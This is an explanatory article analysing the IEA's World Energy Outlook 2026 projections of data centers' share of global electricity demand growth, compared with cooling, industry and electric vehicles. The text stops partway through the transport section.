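# Data centers' share of global electricity demand growth in the IEA's World Energy Outlook 2026

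## What the outlook projects and how a share of growth is measured

Data centers house the computers behind websites, cloud storage and artificial intelligence (AI). Their electricity use is rising fast, but so is demand from air conditioning, factories, cars and other uses. Data centers' share of the growth in demand depends on the projection, the years and the region considered. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that data centers' electricity use will roughly double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2030, while world electricity demand will rise by more than 10,000 TWh over the next decade.

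A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. A conventional data center draws around 10 to 25 megawatts, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*. A site that drew 20 megawatts around the clock would use about 0.18 TWh in a year.

### The agency and its outlook

Industrialized countries founded the IEA in 1974, after the 1973 oil embargo. It has 32 member countries, including the United States, Japan and much of Europe. China and India are "association countries" rather than full members, but the outlook covers them, as any account of world electricity growth must.

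The IEA revises its energy outlook every year to include new energy data, market trends and government policies, so each edition's figures replace those of the one before. It published *World Energy Outlook 2026* on 19 November 2026, during the Hormuz crisis, which it regards as the largest energy shock in history. Even so, the main scenarios changed little from the previous year's, according to Evans (2026) in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief.

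The outlook's projections come from a large simulation model. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model Documentation* (2025) describes the version used for the 2025 edition. The model divides the world into 29 regions and first estimates the services people and firms in each will want, such as tonnes of steel or cooled floor space. It then selects equipment to provide them, largely by cost, and calculates how much fuel and electricity that equipment needs. World electricity demand is the sum of many such calculations, including the one for data centers.

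### Three scenarios, none of them a forecast

The IEA runs the model several times under different assumptions and publishes each run as a scenario. The 2026 edition has the same three main scenarios as the 2025 edition.

The Current Policies Scenario (CPS) includes only policies that are in law or in force, which the IEA calls a narrow reading of policy. According to the 2025 documentation, the model uses the lower end of any target set as a range, does not replace expiring policies with stronger ones, and assumes that new technologies spread more slowly than they have in recent years. Evans argues that the scenario amounts to assuming that governments everywhere abandon their stated plans.

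The Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force. Under the 2025 rules, the IEA's analysts judge whether markets, infrastructure and finance would allow a target to be met, rather than assuming that it will be. They also assume that a policy with an end date will continue at a similar pace afterwards.

The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE) starts with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2100 and works backwards to what the energy system would have to do to meet it. In the 2026 edition, warming first reaches 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades. Data centers' share of demand growth in the NZE therefore applies to a world that meets the goal and should not be read as a projection under present policy.

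The CPS and STEPS project how much energy the world would use if policy, economies, populations and technology costs developed as each scenario assumes. None of the three scenarios is a forecast of what is likely to happen. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) says the agency publishes several scenarios because there is "no single storyline about the future of energy". The agency does publish forecasts elsewhere. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) announced one such report, *Electricity 2026*, which forecasts five years ahead.

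Data centers' share of demand growth depends on the scenario. If governments push electric cars and electric furnaces harder, total electricity demand grows more, so the same increase in data center demand is a smaller share of that growth.

### What counts as electricity demand

The IEA works out electricity demand from the supply side:

*Demand = gross generation − power plants' own use + imports − exports − grid losses*

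Gross generation is all the electricity that generators produce. Power plants use some of it themselves, and the IEA's *Electricity information* (2026) measures this own use as the difference between gross and net production. Grid losses are the electricity lost between the plant and the customer. The IEA's *Electricity Information 2024 Edition* (2024) includes transformer losses in this category, except where the transformer is an integral part of the power plant. Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out.

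Demand is the electricity that reaches users, including homes, offices, factories, vehicles and plants that make hydrogen by splitting water. Generation is always larger, so dividing data center use by world generation gives a lower share of the total than dividing it by world demand. The IEA's data center figure covers electricity used at the site and excludes grid losses, so it should be compared with demand.

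### What counts as a data center

The IEA defines a data center as a facility that houses servers, storage systems and networking equipment, together with the cooling and other systems that keep them running. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports, based on the agency's work, that servers use about 60% of the electricity, and storage and networking about 5% each. Cooling uses 7% to 30%, depending on the site's efficiency.

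All the electricity used to cool data centers counts as part of their demand, separate from space cooling, which covers the air conditioning and fans people use for comfort. The IEA also places data centers in the services sector, which is part of buildings. Comparing data centers with buildings therefore counts the data centers twice, unless they are first subtracted from the buildings figure.

The definition covers companies' own (enterprise) data centers, those that rent out space or computing to other firms, and very large "hyperscale" sites. It includes all the work done at these sites, so AI demand is only part of data center demand, though many news stories treat the two as the same.

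The IEA counts the network equipment that links servers inside a data center, but not the telecom networks that connect the data center to its users, such as 5G towers. Some estimates of the electricity use of "digital technology" also count those networks, which raises their totals.

The IEA's data center figures seem to leave out most cryptocurrency mining, because the agency builds its estimate from server shipments and none of its three kinds of site is a mining operation. But its definition does not mention mining, and miners' warehouses full of computers would seem to fit the words "facilities that house information technology equipment". It is safest to check whether an IEA figure includes mining before comparing it with an estimate that does.

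### Growth rate, share of total and share of growth

Three different percentages circulate in reports about data centers and electricity.

One measure is the growth rate, the percentage by which data centers' electricity use rises over some period, and it produces the most dramatic numbers. Spencer Jones (2026) reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* that worldwide data center demand rose 17% in 2025 and demand from AI-focused data centers rose 50%, while total electricity demand rose 3%. But a small source of demand can grow very fast and still add little.

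Data centers' share of total electricity use is the electricity they use in a year divided by all electricity used that year. The IEA estimates that this share was around 1.5% worldwide in 2024.

Data centers' share of growth is the part of the increase in electricity demand that they account for. The IEA projected in April 2025 that this share would be under 10% worldwide up to 2030, but nearly half in the United States and more than half in Japan, according to *IEA Report*, a summary by ERRA, an association of energy regulators.

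It is easy to confuse a share of demand growth with a share of total demand. Penn State's *World Energy Outlook*, a university course page, puts data centers and AI at 10% of worldwide electricity consumption, more than six times the IEA's figure for 2024. Most likely, someone mistook a share of growth of about 10% for a share of the total.

### The formula and an example

The definition of the share of growth is short:

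*Share of growth = increase in one use ÷ increase in all uses, over the same years*

A little algebra connects it to the other two measures. The increase in one use equals its starting amount multiplied by its percentage growth, and the increase in all uses equals the starting total multiplied by the total's percentage growth. Dividing the first by the second gives:

*Share of growth = starting share of total × (percentage growth of the use ÷ percentage growth of the total)*

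A hypothetical country consumes 1,000 TWh of electricity a year, and one use accounts for 20 TWh of that, or 2%. Some years later, this use has doubled to 40 TWh, and the country's total has grown by 20%, to 1,200 TWh.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the use | 20 ÷ 20 | 100% |
| Share of total at the start | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 2% |
| Share of total at the end | 40 ÷ 1,200 | 3.3% |
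| Share of growth | 20 ÷ 200 | 10% |

The second formula gives the same answer, 2% × (100 ÷ 20) = 10%. So it is true that this use doubled, that it still takes only about a thirtieth of the country's electricity, and that it accounted for a tenth of the growth. Each of these statements, read alone, would leave a very different impression.

The result depends heavily on how much other electricity use grows. If data centers' use still doubles but the country's total grows by 40%, their share of the growth falls to 5%. If the total grows by only 4%, their share is 50%. This largely explains how data centers could account for nearly half of the growth in the United States and under a tenth worldwide in the same projection. The United States has a disproportionately large share of the world's data centers, and the IEA finds that emerging and developing economies remain the main source of electricity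 demand growth, which makes the world total rise faster.

The share can exceed 100%. If the invented country's total demand rose by 10 TWh while the one use rose by 20 TWh, the share would be 200%, because all other uses combined had fallen by 10 TWh. The measure is not useful where total demand is flat or shrinking.

Published figures for 2025 put data centers' starting share of global electricity demand at 1.5%, with their demand growing 17% and total demand growing 3%. The same formula gives data centers about 8.5% of that year's growth. But the 3% is rounded. If the true figure were 2.5%, the answer would be about 10%, and if it were 3.5%, about 7%. Where possible, it is better to divide data centers' growth in terawatt-hours by total growth in terawatt-hours than to work from rounded percentages.

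Using annual growth rates causes a subtler error, because the formula needs the growth over the whole period. If the changes in the invented country took five years, the use grew by 14.9% a year and the total by 3.7% a year. Putting those rates into the formula gives 8% instead of the correct 10%, because compounding adds more to the faster-growing quantity.

Data centers' share of demand growth should be calculated from increases over the same years. The outlook's headline numbers cover different periods. Data centers add roughly 500 TWh by 2030, while the world adds more than 10,000 TWh over a decade that ends years later. Dividing the first increase by the second gives a share of about 5%. If both data centers and total demand keep growing after 2030, that share is too low for either period, because ending both counts in 2030 shrinks the total increase and running both for the full decade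 enlarges the data centers' increase.

For the 2025 edition, the IEA used 2023 as its formal base year, the latest with complete data on energy demand and production, and estimated 2024 from partial data. An increase "since 2024" in that edition therefore starts from an estimate. If the IEA later revised that estimate, data centers' share of growth would change even if the 2030 projection stayed the same.

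## The data center share in the outlook's scenarios

By the IEA's figures, data centers account for 9% to 10% of the growth in world electricity demand between 2025 and 2030. Their share from 2025 to 2035 is probably closer to 7%, but that estimate depends on an older and much less certain projection of their electricity use in 2035.

### The two headline figures

The outlook's data center projection is part of its Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS). In that scenario, data centers use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) gives the same total and describes it as double the current level, which implies current use of about 500 TWh a year.

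The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published earlier in 2026, gives a more exact starting point of 485 TWh for data centers' electricity use in 2025. It projects 950 TWh in 2030, about 5% below the outlook's figure of roughly 1,000 TWh. The IEA may have raised its projection, or the difference may be rounding, since "roughly 1,000" could mean anything from about 950 to 1,050 TWh. If the outlook's figure is taken as exactly 1,000 TWh, data centers' use rises by 515 TWh between 2025 and 2030.

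The period for the world figure, a rise of more than 10,000 TWh over the next decade, is less precise. It most naturally means 2025 to 2035, since the outlook dates from late 2026, when 2025 was the last full year. A rise of around 10,000 TWh in ten years would be unsurprising in either the CPS or the STEPS, so the size of the increase doesn't identify the scenario. In the 2025 edition's CPS, world demand grew by almost 1,000 TWh a year, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, and Evans found little change in the main scenarios since then.

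The world figure is "more than" 10,000 TWh, so dividing by exactly 10,000 gives an upper limit for each share. If the true rise were 11,000 TWh, every ten-year share would be about a tenth lower.

### From 2025 to 2030

The mismatched headline figures give a share of 5%. A like-for-like comparison needs a world total for 2030. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* forecasts that global consumption will rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. That is an increase of 5,400 TWh, or roughly 1,100 TWh a year.

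With the same five years on both sides, the share nearly doubles. How far it moves after that depends on which data center figures go into the calculation:

| Data center use, 2025 to 2030 | Increase | Share of 5,400 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 485 to 950 TWh (the IEA's projection from earlier in 2026) | 465 TWh | 8.6% |
| 500 to 1,000 TWh (the headline in round numbers) | 500 TWh | 9.3% |
| 485 to 1,000 TWh (measured start, outlook's 2030 figure) | 515 TWh | 9.5% |
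| 485 to 1,050 TWh (top of what "roughly 1,000" could mean) | 565 TWh | 10.5% |

Rounding in the world totals affects the share less. If the true increase were 5,300 TWh instead of 5,400, the share would be 9.7% instead of 9.5%, and if it were 5,500 TWh, the share would be 9.4%.

A bigger weakness in this calculation is that the 1,000 TWh comes from a scenario and the 5,400 TWh from a forecast, and the IEA did not design the two to be combined. If world demand in the STEPS grew by 1,000 TWh every year, it would rise by 5,000 TWh by 2030, and data centers' share of that growth would be 10.3%.

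The IEA's own published share provides a check. *Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) projects that data centers' electricity use will grow from around 415 TWh in 2024 to around 950 TWh in 2030, and puts this at "slightly less than 10%" of global demand growth. Since the increase is 535 TWh, global demand must rise by somewhat more than 5,350 TWh. *Electricity 2026* implies a larger rise over the same six years. Removing 2025's growth of 3% from that year's total of 28,200 TWh gives about 27,400 TWh for 2024, which implies an increase of about 6,200 TWh by 2030. Data centers' share of that increase would be 8.6%.

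The most likely explanation is that the IEA divided by a projection in which world demand grows more slowly than in *Electricity 2026*. If demand also grows more slowly in the 2026 outlook's STEPS, data centers' share in that scenario is closer to 10% than to 9%. Either way, the estimates are within about two percentage points of one another, and none is near the 5% implied by the two headline figures.

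In the same report, electricity use at sites built mainly for AI more than triples between 2025 and 2030 to around 465 TWh, an increase of at least 310 TWh. That is about two-thirds of the projected growth in all data centers' use, and close to 6% of the growth in world electricity demand. Conventional data centers account for the remaining third, so attributing all data center growth to AI would overstate AI's part by about half. The division is rough because AI-focused sites can do other work and conventional sites can run AI models.

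### Why doubling adds so little

Data center demand would have to grow by nearly 16% a year to rise from 485 to 1,000 TWh in five years. *Electricity 2026* projects that world demand will grow by 3.6% a year over the same period. Data center demand is therefore growing more than four times as fast as total demand, yet it accounts for less than a tenth of the increase.

Data centers account for only a little over 9% of the growth in world electricity demand because they used so little at the start. In 2025 they used 485 of 28,200 TWh, or 1.7% of the total (1.8% with the rounder figure of 500 TWh). Over five years their use grows by 106% and world demand by 19%, a ratio of about 5.5. Multiplying 1.7% by 5.5 gives their share of the growth. If data centers had started at 10% of world demand and grown just as fast, they would have accounted for more than half of the increase.

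All other uses together add about 4,900 TWh by 2030, roughly ten times what the world's data centers used in 2025. Most of this increase comes from countries where electricity use is rising throughout the economy. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, emerging economies account for nearly 80% of the additional consumption through 2030, and China alone for close to 50%. China's share of the 5,400 TWh total increase is therefore about 2,700 TWh, about five times the increase from all the world's data centers, including those in China.

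The IEA expects US electricity demand to grow by nearly 2% a year through 2030, with data centers accounting for around half of the increase.

If data centers' electricity use stayed at 485 TWh, world demand would still reach about 33,100 TWh in 2030, growing by about 3.2% a year instead of 3.6%.

Data centers matter more to the acceleration in electricity demand than to demand growth as a whole. Down To Earth reports that the world adds roughly 1,100 TWh each year to 2030, about 50% more than in an average year of the past decade. That is an increase of around 360 TWh a year. Data centers add about 100 TWh a year to 2030, which could explain at most 29% of the increase. The actual share is lower because data centers were already adding some demand each year during the past decade. Claims that data centers are "driving" the new growth in electricity demand are easier to defend if they refer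 to this acceleration, though most of the acceleration has other causes.

Data centers' share of demand growth also rises within the five-year period. If data center demand and world demand each grew at a steady rate, data centers would account for about 7.5% of the world's increase in 2026 and nearly 12% in 2030. At those rates, they would not account for half of the yearly increase until about 2043. Data center demand is unlikely to keep growing 16% a year for that long, and an earlier IEA projection shows its growth slowing sharply after 2030.

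Data centers' share of total electricity demand reaches about 3% by 2030. This is the result of dividing 1,000 TWh of data center demand by 33,600 TWh of total demand, and the IEA also puts the share at around 3% for its projection of 950 TWh.

### From 2025 to 2035

Calculating data centers' share of demand growth over ten years requires a figure for their consumption in 2035, but the headline figure of 1,000 TWh is for 2030. The nearest substitute is an earlier IEA base case. Khattak, in *Power consumed by data centres could reach 1,200 TWh by 2035*, reports that this base case projected data center consumption of around 945 TWh in 2030 and as much as 1,200 TWh in 2035.

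Data center demand rises by 715 TWh, from 485 to 1,200 TWh, which is 7.2% of the 10,000 TWh growth in world demand. This share combines a data center figure from the older edition with a world figure from the new one, and the older projection has a slightly lower 2030 level. Adding the older projection's increase after 2030 (255 TWh) to the new outlook's 1,000 TWh for 2030 gives 1,255 TWh in 2035 and a share of 7.7%.

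The ten-year share is lower than the five-year share because data center growth in that base case slows to about 5% a year after 2030. Rising from the outlook's 1,000 TWh in 2030 to 1,200 TWh in 2035 would add 200 TWh. If world demand followed the *Electricity 2026* forecast to 2030 and grew by 10,000 TWh over the full ten years, it would rise by 4,600 TWh between 2030 and 2035. Data centers would account for 4.3% of that growth, less than half their share in the previous five years.

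But the slowdown is the least certain part of the projection. The IEA says that investment in relieving shortages of chips and energy equipment, together with heavier uses of AI, could make data center demand higher than expected after 2030. The table shows what other 2035 values would imply, starting from 485 TWh in 2025 and holding world growth at 10,000 TWh:

| Data center use in 2035 | What it would mean | Increase since 2025 | Share of ten-year growth | Share of total in 2035 |
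|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 TWh | No growth after 2030 | 515 TWh | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 1,200 TWh | The earlier IEA base case | 715 TWh | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| 1,515 TWh | The same increase after 2030 as before it | 1,030 TWh | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| 1,680 TWh | The top of an earlier IEA range | 1,195 TWh | 12.0% | 4.4% |
| 2,000 TWh | A second doubling | 1,515 TWh | 15.2% | 5.2% |

PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports that data centers would use about 4.4% of the world's electricity in 2035 at the upper end of the IEA's earlier range. Multiplying that share by a world total of 38,200 TWh (28,200 plus 10,000) gives the 1,680 TWh figure.

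The higher rows slightly overstate the share, because data centers are part of world demand. If data centers used 2,000 TWh in 2035 instead of 1,200 and nothing else changed, world demand would grow by 10,800 TWh, and data centers would account for 14% of that growth.

The first row gives about 5%, the same as dividing the two headline figures. So 5% is a valid ten-year share only if data center demand stops growing in 2030, and no IEA source suggests that it will. For the ten-year share to match the 9.5% of the first five years, data centers would have to use about 1,440 TWh in 2035, which is well above the earlier base case but below the top of the earlier range.

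In the 1,200 TWh case, data centers' share of total demand rises only from 3.0% to 3.1% after 2030. A use's share of total demand rises only while its share of growth is larger, and data centers' 4.3% share of growth after 2030 is not much larger than 3.0%. Data center demand may therefore grow unusually fast in the years to 2030, and its share of growth over those years alone is not a reliable estimate of its share over the decade.

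### The revised 2025 baseline

The IEA's July 2026 update, *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, estimates that the world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, 400 TWh more than the estimate in *Electricity 2026*. It forecasts that demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, when it will reach 30,700 TWh.

A 1.4% revision to the baseline barely affects data centers' share of total demand, since 485 TWh is 1.7% of either the old or the new figure. It can affect their share of growth much more, because the 400 TWh revision is 7% of the 5,400 TWh increase. Subtracting the new baseline of 28,600 TWh from the old 2030 forecast of 33,600 TWh would give an increase of only 5,000 TWh. Data centers' share of growth would then rise from 9.5% to 10.3% without any change in how much electricity they or anyone else will use.

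That subtraction is almost certainly wrong. Getting from 30,700 TWh in 2027 to 33,600 TWh in 2030 would require world demand growth to slow to about 3% a year, just after the update had raised it to 3.8%. Applying the forecast's growth rate to the new baseline is more reasonable. At 3.6% a year, demand would rise from 28,600 TWh to about 34,100 TWh in 2030, an increase of around 5,500 TWh. Data centers would account for 9.3% of that increase, almost the same share as before the revision.

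The update also warns that the fighting in the Middle East and wider geopolitical tensions could hold down electricity demand. If that happened while data center construction continued, data centers' share of demand growth would rise. An economic slump would be more likely to affect both overall demand and construction, since construction depends on borrowing and on investors' confidence in AI.

### Current policies and net zero

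Data centers' share also changes between scenarios, mostly because total demand does. Energy policy has considerable influence over how many cars, boilers and furnaces run on electricity, but no direct control over how many servers technology companies buy. The increase in data center demand therefore probably varies less between policy scenarios than the increase in world demand, and treating the data center increase as fixed is a reasonable first approximation.

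For the CPS, the nearest available figure for growth in global electricity demand is the 2025 edition's, almost 1,000 TWh a year. At that rate, demand would grow by just under 5,000 TWh over five years, and a 515 TWh increase in data centers' use would be slightly more than 10% of that growth. Over ten years, the 715 TWh increase would be slightly more than 7%.

These shares are very close to the ones calculated above. A large gap between the CPS and the STEPS would be surprising, because some of the additional policies in the STEPS raise electricity demand, such as support for electric cars and heat pumps, while others lower it, such as stricter efficiency standards for appliances and buildings. The scenario definitions alone do not show which effect is larger.

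The NZE differs more. To meet its temperature goal, the world has to replace much of the oil, gas and coal burned in vehicles, buildings and factories, a large part of it with electricity, so world electricity demand grows faster. Suppose, for illustration, that demand grew by 50% more than the headline figure, or by 15,000 TWh over ten years and 7,500 TWh over the first five. With the same number of servers running, data centers' share of the growth would fall to 6.9% for 2025 to 2030 and 4.8% for 2025 to 2035. If the NZE also brought more efficient servers and cooling, the share would fall further.

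A low share in the NZE therefore does not mean that data centers would use little electricity in a world that limits warming to 1.5°C. They would have to compete with more new demand from other users for the same power lines, transformers and generating plants.

The Hormuz crisis could push the real world partway in that direction. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, told Evans that the crisis is "turbocharging" electrification, and the outlook includes an additional case in which oil and gas decline more steeply because of how countries respond to it. If electricity replaces part of that fuel, total demand will grow faster than in the main scenarios and data centers' share of the growth will be smaller. But governments at the COP31 climate talks in November 2026 failed to adopt a goal of 35% electrification by 2035.

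AI could also raise total demand indirectly, by making economies grow faster. The IEA estimates that this extra growth could increase global energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%, depending on how widely people and firms adopt AI. That estimate covers all energy, so it does not show how much electricity demand would rise. Any extra electricity used in homes, offices and factories as a result would count as growth in those uses, lowering data centers' share even though AI had caused it. The agency finds that energy policies and technologies affect energy demand much more than this extra economic growth would.

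## Cooling, industry, transport and other sources of growth

Uses other than data centers account for more than 9,000 TWh, or about 93%, of the growth in world electricity demand between 2025 and 2035. Industry adds the most, followed by space cooling. Electric vehicles and household appliances probably also each add more than data centers.

All figures here are for the STEPS unless otherwise stated. The cooling figure comes from the 2026 outlook. Most of the others come from the IEA's 2025 edition, a reasonable substitute because the main scenarios changed little between the two. The 2025 edition measures growth over the eleven years from 2024 to 2035, when total demand rises by nearly 1,000 TWh a year. Shares from that edition are therefore based on a total of just under 11,000 TWh rather than the 10,000 TWh in the 2026 headline.

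### How much space cooling adds

Electricity use for cooling grows by 1,700 TWh by 2035 in the 2026 STEPS, according to EconoTimes' *Building Cooling Needs Are Overtaking Heating Needs, IEA Says*. That is about 17% of a 10,000 TWh rise in total demand. Four months earlier, the IEA's *Cooling a hotter world* (2026) had put the increase at 1,600 TWh, which would make the share 16%.

Cooling uses around 2,900 TWh a year, roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. Adding 1,700 TWh would bring it to 4,600 TWh, a rise of 59%, or 4.7% a year. Data centers' use grows more than three times as fast up to 2030, but cooling adds more than twice as much electricity over the decade because it starts at six times the data centers' 485 TWh.

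Cooling demand has grown by 50% since 2015 and accounted for 14% of global electricity demand growth over that time, which works out to about 970 TWh. The increase over the next ten years would be three-quarters larger.

The IEA has raised its projection for growth in air conditioning demand over successive editions. The 2024 edition projected that air conditioning would add over 1,200 TWh by 2035, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2024*. That edition counted growth from 2023, so the revision since then is larger than the 500 TWh gap between the projections.

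### Income, ownership and temperature

Most of the growth comes from people buying their first air conditioner. EconoTimes reports that 85% of households in emerging and developing economies outside China live with high temperatures, and fewer than 20% of those households own an air conditioner. In Japan and the United States, nearly 90% of households own one.

Income explains much of that gap. The IEA finds that in sub-Saharan Africa, hardly anyone outside the richest fifth of the population uses an air conditioner, partly because many homes have no electricity. As incomes rise in hot countries, large numbers of households become able to afford one at around the same time, and falling prices make this happen sooner. Manufacturers shipped 200 million air conditioners in 2024.

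The 2025 edition projects that the number of air conditioners worldwide will grow by 50% by 2035, with emerging and developing economies accounting for 90% of the growth in ownership. Over the same period, homes' electricity use for cooling rises by 740 TWh to 2,100 TWh, an increase of 54%. Because the two percentages are so close, the average unit's consumption must barely change. More efficient machines offset longer hours of use, so the increase in demand comes mainly from the additional units. Offices, shops and other commercial buildings account for the rest of cooling demand.

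Higher temperatures add to the effect of income on cooling demand. The 2025 edition separates the two effects for peak demand, the highest load that power systems have to meet. Air conditioning that people buy and run because they are richer adds around 330 gigawatts to the global peak by 2035, and hotter weather adds another 170 gigawatts. The split could be different for yearly electricity use, since a hot spell raises the peak more than it raises the annual total.

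Weather also makes cooling demand vary from year to year, so a single mild or hot year is a poor guide to the trend to 2035. Analysts measure the need for cooling in "cooling degree days", which reflect how far and for how long outdoor temperatures exceed a comfortable level. Cooling degree days were 25% higher in 2024 than in 2020 in China and Europe, and almost 50% higher in Japan and Korea. In 2025 the worldwide count fell by over 6%, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Extra heating demand offset most of the difference, and the net effect on electricity use was under 10 TWh.

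### Efficiency and the peak

The best air conditioners on sale are up to four times as efficient as the worst, and more than twice as efficient as the average unit sold. Buyers tend to look at the purchase price, so removing the worst models from the market depends largely on government standards. More than 100 countries now have such standards, but their strictness varies widely. India has tightened its requirements every two to four years since 2009, but they are still only about half as strict as Japan's.

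Cooling demand will generally grow most in countries where the air conditioners on sale are least efficient. The 2025 edition estimates that if every major market with an efficiency standard raised it to Japan's level, household cooling demand in 2035 would be 25% below the projected 2,100 TWh. The saving of about 525 TWh is as much as the total growth in data centers' electricity use between 2025 and 2030.

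In the 2025 edition's Current Policies Scenario, where standards stay unchanged, cooling adds almost 1,500 TWh by 2035, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration. The 2026 STEPS figure is higher even though STEPS assumes stronger policy, which suggests that the IEA raised its estimate of underlying cooling demand between the two editions.

Insulation, shading and ventilation reduce the heat that an air conditioner has to remove. According to the IEA, a unit set at 26°C with a fan running gives the same comfort as one set at 24°C without a fan and uses around 25% less energy.

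Annual totals understate the burden that cooling puts on power grids. Cooling takes about 10% of the world's yearly electricity but 30% of peak demand, because people run their air conditioners in the same months and at the same hours. In 2025 it contributed 1,400 gigawatts to peaks across the world's markets, more than four times its average load over the year. Data centers run fairly steadily day and night. Their demand grows by 715 TWh over the decade, which is a load of about 80 gigawatts if spread evenly, while cooling adds about 500 gigawatts to the peak. Cooling therefore adds a little over twice as much as data centers to yearly electricity use but about six times as much to peak demand, which matters more for planning power plants and transmission lines.

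### The heat-wave case

The outlook also includes a sensitivity case, which reruns the projection with stronger, longer and more frequent heat waves. As the IEA described it in July 2026, the case assumes a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean's surface, in 2026–27, and weather of similar severity every three years after that. In this case, cooling uses around 700 TWh more electricity in 2035 than in the STEPS.

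More than 60% of the extra demand, or at least 420 TWh, comes from additional air conditioners. The rest comes from people running existing units for longer. Households that buy a unit during a heat wave keep it and use it in ordinary summers too, so a run of hot years raises demand permanently.

The extra 700 TWh from worse heat waves raises cooling's increase to 2,400 TWh and the world's to 10,700 TWh. Cooling's share of growth rises from 17% to 22%, while data centers' share falls from 7.2% to 6.7%, even though their electricity use doesn't change. The extra cooling demand is nearly as large as data centers' entire ten-year increase.

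EconoTimes describes the 700 TWh as "40% more", which is correct relative to the 1,700 TWh increase, but it is about 15% of all the electricity used for cooling in 2035. The IIR described a case of the same size from the 2024 outlook as 20% more than the STEPS projection, apparently relative to total cooling demand. About 80% of the additional demand in that case came from emerging and developing economies.

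It is unclear how likely this case is. The IEA says the assumptions are subject to considerable uncertainty, and a severe event every three years is a modelling convenience rather than a climate forecast. The case is better evidence of how strongly cooling responds to heat than of the level of demand in 2035.

### Cooling's 40% share of useful energy

Evans reports that in the 2026 outlook, cooling drives 40% of the rise in the world's useful energy over the next decade. Useful energy is the heat, cold, motion or light that people receive after losses in their equipment. Cooling's share of growth in electricity demand is smaller, at 17%.

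The gap arises largely because air conditioners use electricity to move heat out of a room, typically three or more units of heat for each unit of electricity. At a ratio of four to one, 1,700 TWh of electricity would deliver 6,800 TWh of cooling. An electric car's motor, by contrast, can't deliver more energy as motion than it receives as electricity.

Switching from fuel to electricity further widens the gap between cooling's share of growth in useful energy and its share of growth in electricity demand. When a driver replaces a gasoline car with an electric one and drives the same distance, electricity demand rises but useful energy (the motion of the car) does not. The same is true when a family replaces a gas boiler with a heat pump. Because these changes add only to electricity demand, cooling makes up a larger share of the growth in useful energy. Cooling accounts for less than 20%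 of electricity demand growth, not 40%.

### Industry

Industrial demand grows by around 260 TWh a year in the 2025 edition, or about 2,600 TWh over ten years. That is 26% of growth if total demand rises by 1,000 TWh a year. The IEA gives the share as "roughly 30%", which is somewhat higher than its own numbers imply. Other figures in the same edition support the lower value. Industry used about 10,900 TWh in 2024, and growth of 2.1% a year for eleven years would add 2,800 TWh, or 26% of total growth of just under 11,000 TWh.

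About 85% of this growth comes from higher output and a shift toward industries that already run mostly on electricity. New electric technologies, such as electric furnaces that replace coal and gas, account for only about 15%.

What the IEA calls non-energy-intensive industries, such as machinery, food and other light manufacturing, add 2,100 TWh to electricity demand between 2024 and 2035, three-quarters of industry's total increase. Much of their energy goes into motors that turn, cut, pump and convey, and the heat they need is at fairly low temperatures, which electric equipment can supply easily. In machinery, the fastest-growing branch, electricity demand rises by 50% by 2035, mainly because factories make more goods in much the same way. Electricity's share of the energy the branch uses rises by only two percentage points.

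The shift toward light industry holds down total energy use, because one unit of energy produces almost ten times as much economic value in light industry as in heavy industry. If the mix of industries stayed as it is, industrial energy demand in 2035 would be 19% higher. But light industry gets a larger share of its energy from electricity, so electricity demand grows faster than total industrial energy use.

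Heavy industry (steel, cement, chemicals, aluminum and other metals, and paper) accounts for the remaining quarter, or about 700 TWh in eleven years. Almost two-thirds of its energy is used for heat above 400°C, which is difficult or expensive to produce with today's electric equipment. Steel is a partial exception because it can be made in electric arc furnaces, which mostly melt scrap and need as little as a tenth of the energy that blast furnaces do. Their spread raises electricity's share of steelmaking energy by three percentage points by 2035. Steel output grows by only 1% a year and cement output by 0.6%.

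Aluminum and basic chemicals grow faster, at around 2% a year, partly because makers of solar panels and electric vehicles need them. Battery and semiconductor plants are also large new loads, and the IEA lists them among the reasons for industrial growth in the United States. The energy transition and the AI boom therefore raise electricity demand in factories too. The IEA's data center figure excludes this demand, including the electricity used to make chips for data centers, because it counts as industry.

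### Electric vehicles

Electric vehicles are the clearest case of electricity replacing another fuel. The 2025 edition reports their effect mainly as oil savings and as a share of transport energy, so the increase in terawatt-hours has to be calculated.

Transport accounts for about 15% of the projected growth in global electricity demand from 2024 to 2035, assuming it keeps its 28% share of final energy use (the energy that reaches users). In 2024, the world's final energy use was around 450 exajoules, of which transport used 126. Electricity supplied 2% of transport's energy, or around 700 TWh, including the electricity for trains (one exajoule is about 278 TWh). By 2035, electricity is projected to supply 6% of transport's energy, and total final energy use is projected to reach just over 500 exajoules. Transport would then use about 2,300 TWh of electricity, an increase of around 1,600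 TWh.

Because both percentages are rounded, the true increase could be anywhere from 1,250 to 2,000 TWh. The oil figures provide a rough check. Electric vehicles save over 10 million barrels of oil a day by 2035, compared with less than 1.5 million in 2024. A barrel of road fuel holds about 1,600 kilowatt-hours, so the additional 8.5 million barrels a day contain roughly 5,000 TWh a year. Electric cars are two to four times as efficient as combustion-engine cars. If they are three times as efficient, replacing that fuel takes about 1,650 TWh of electricity a year, very close to the first estimate.

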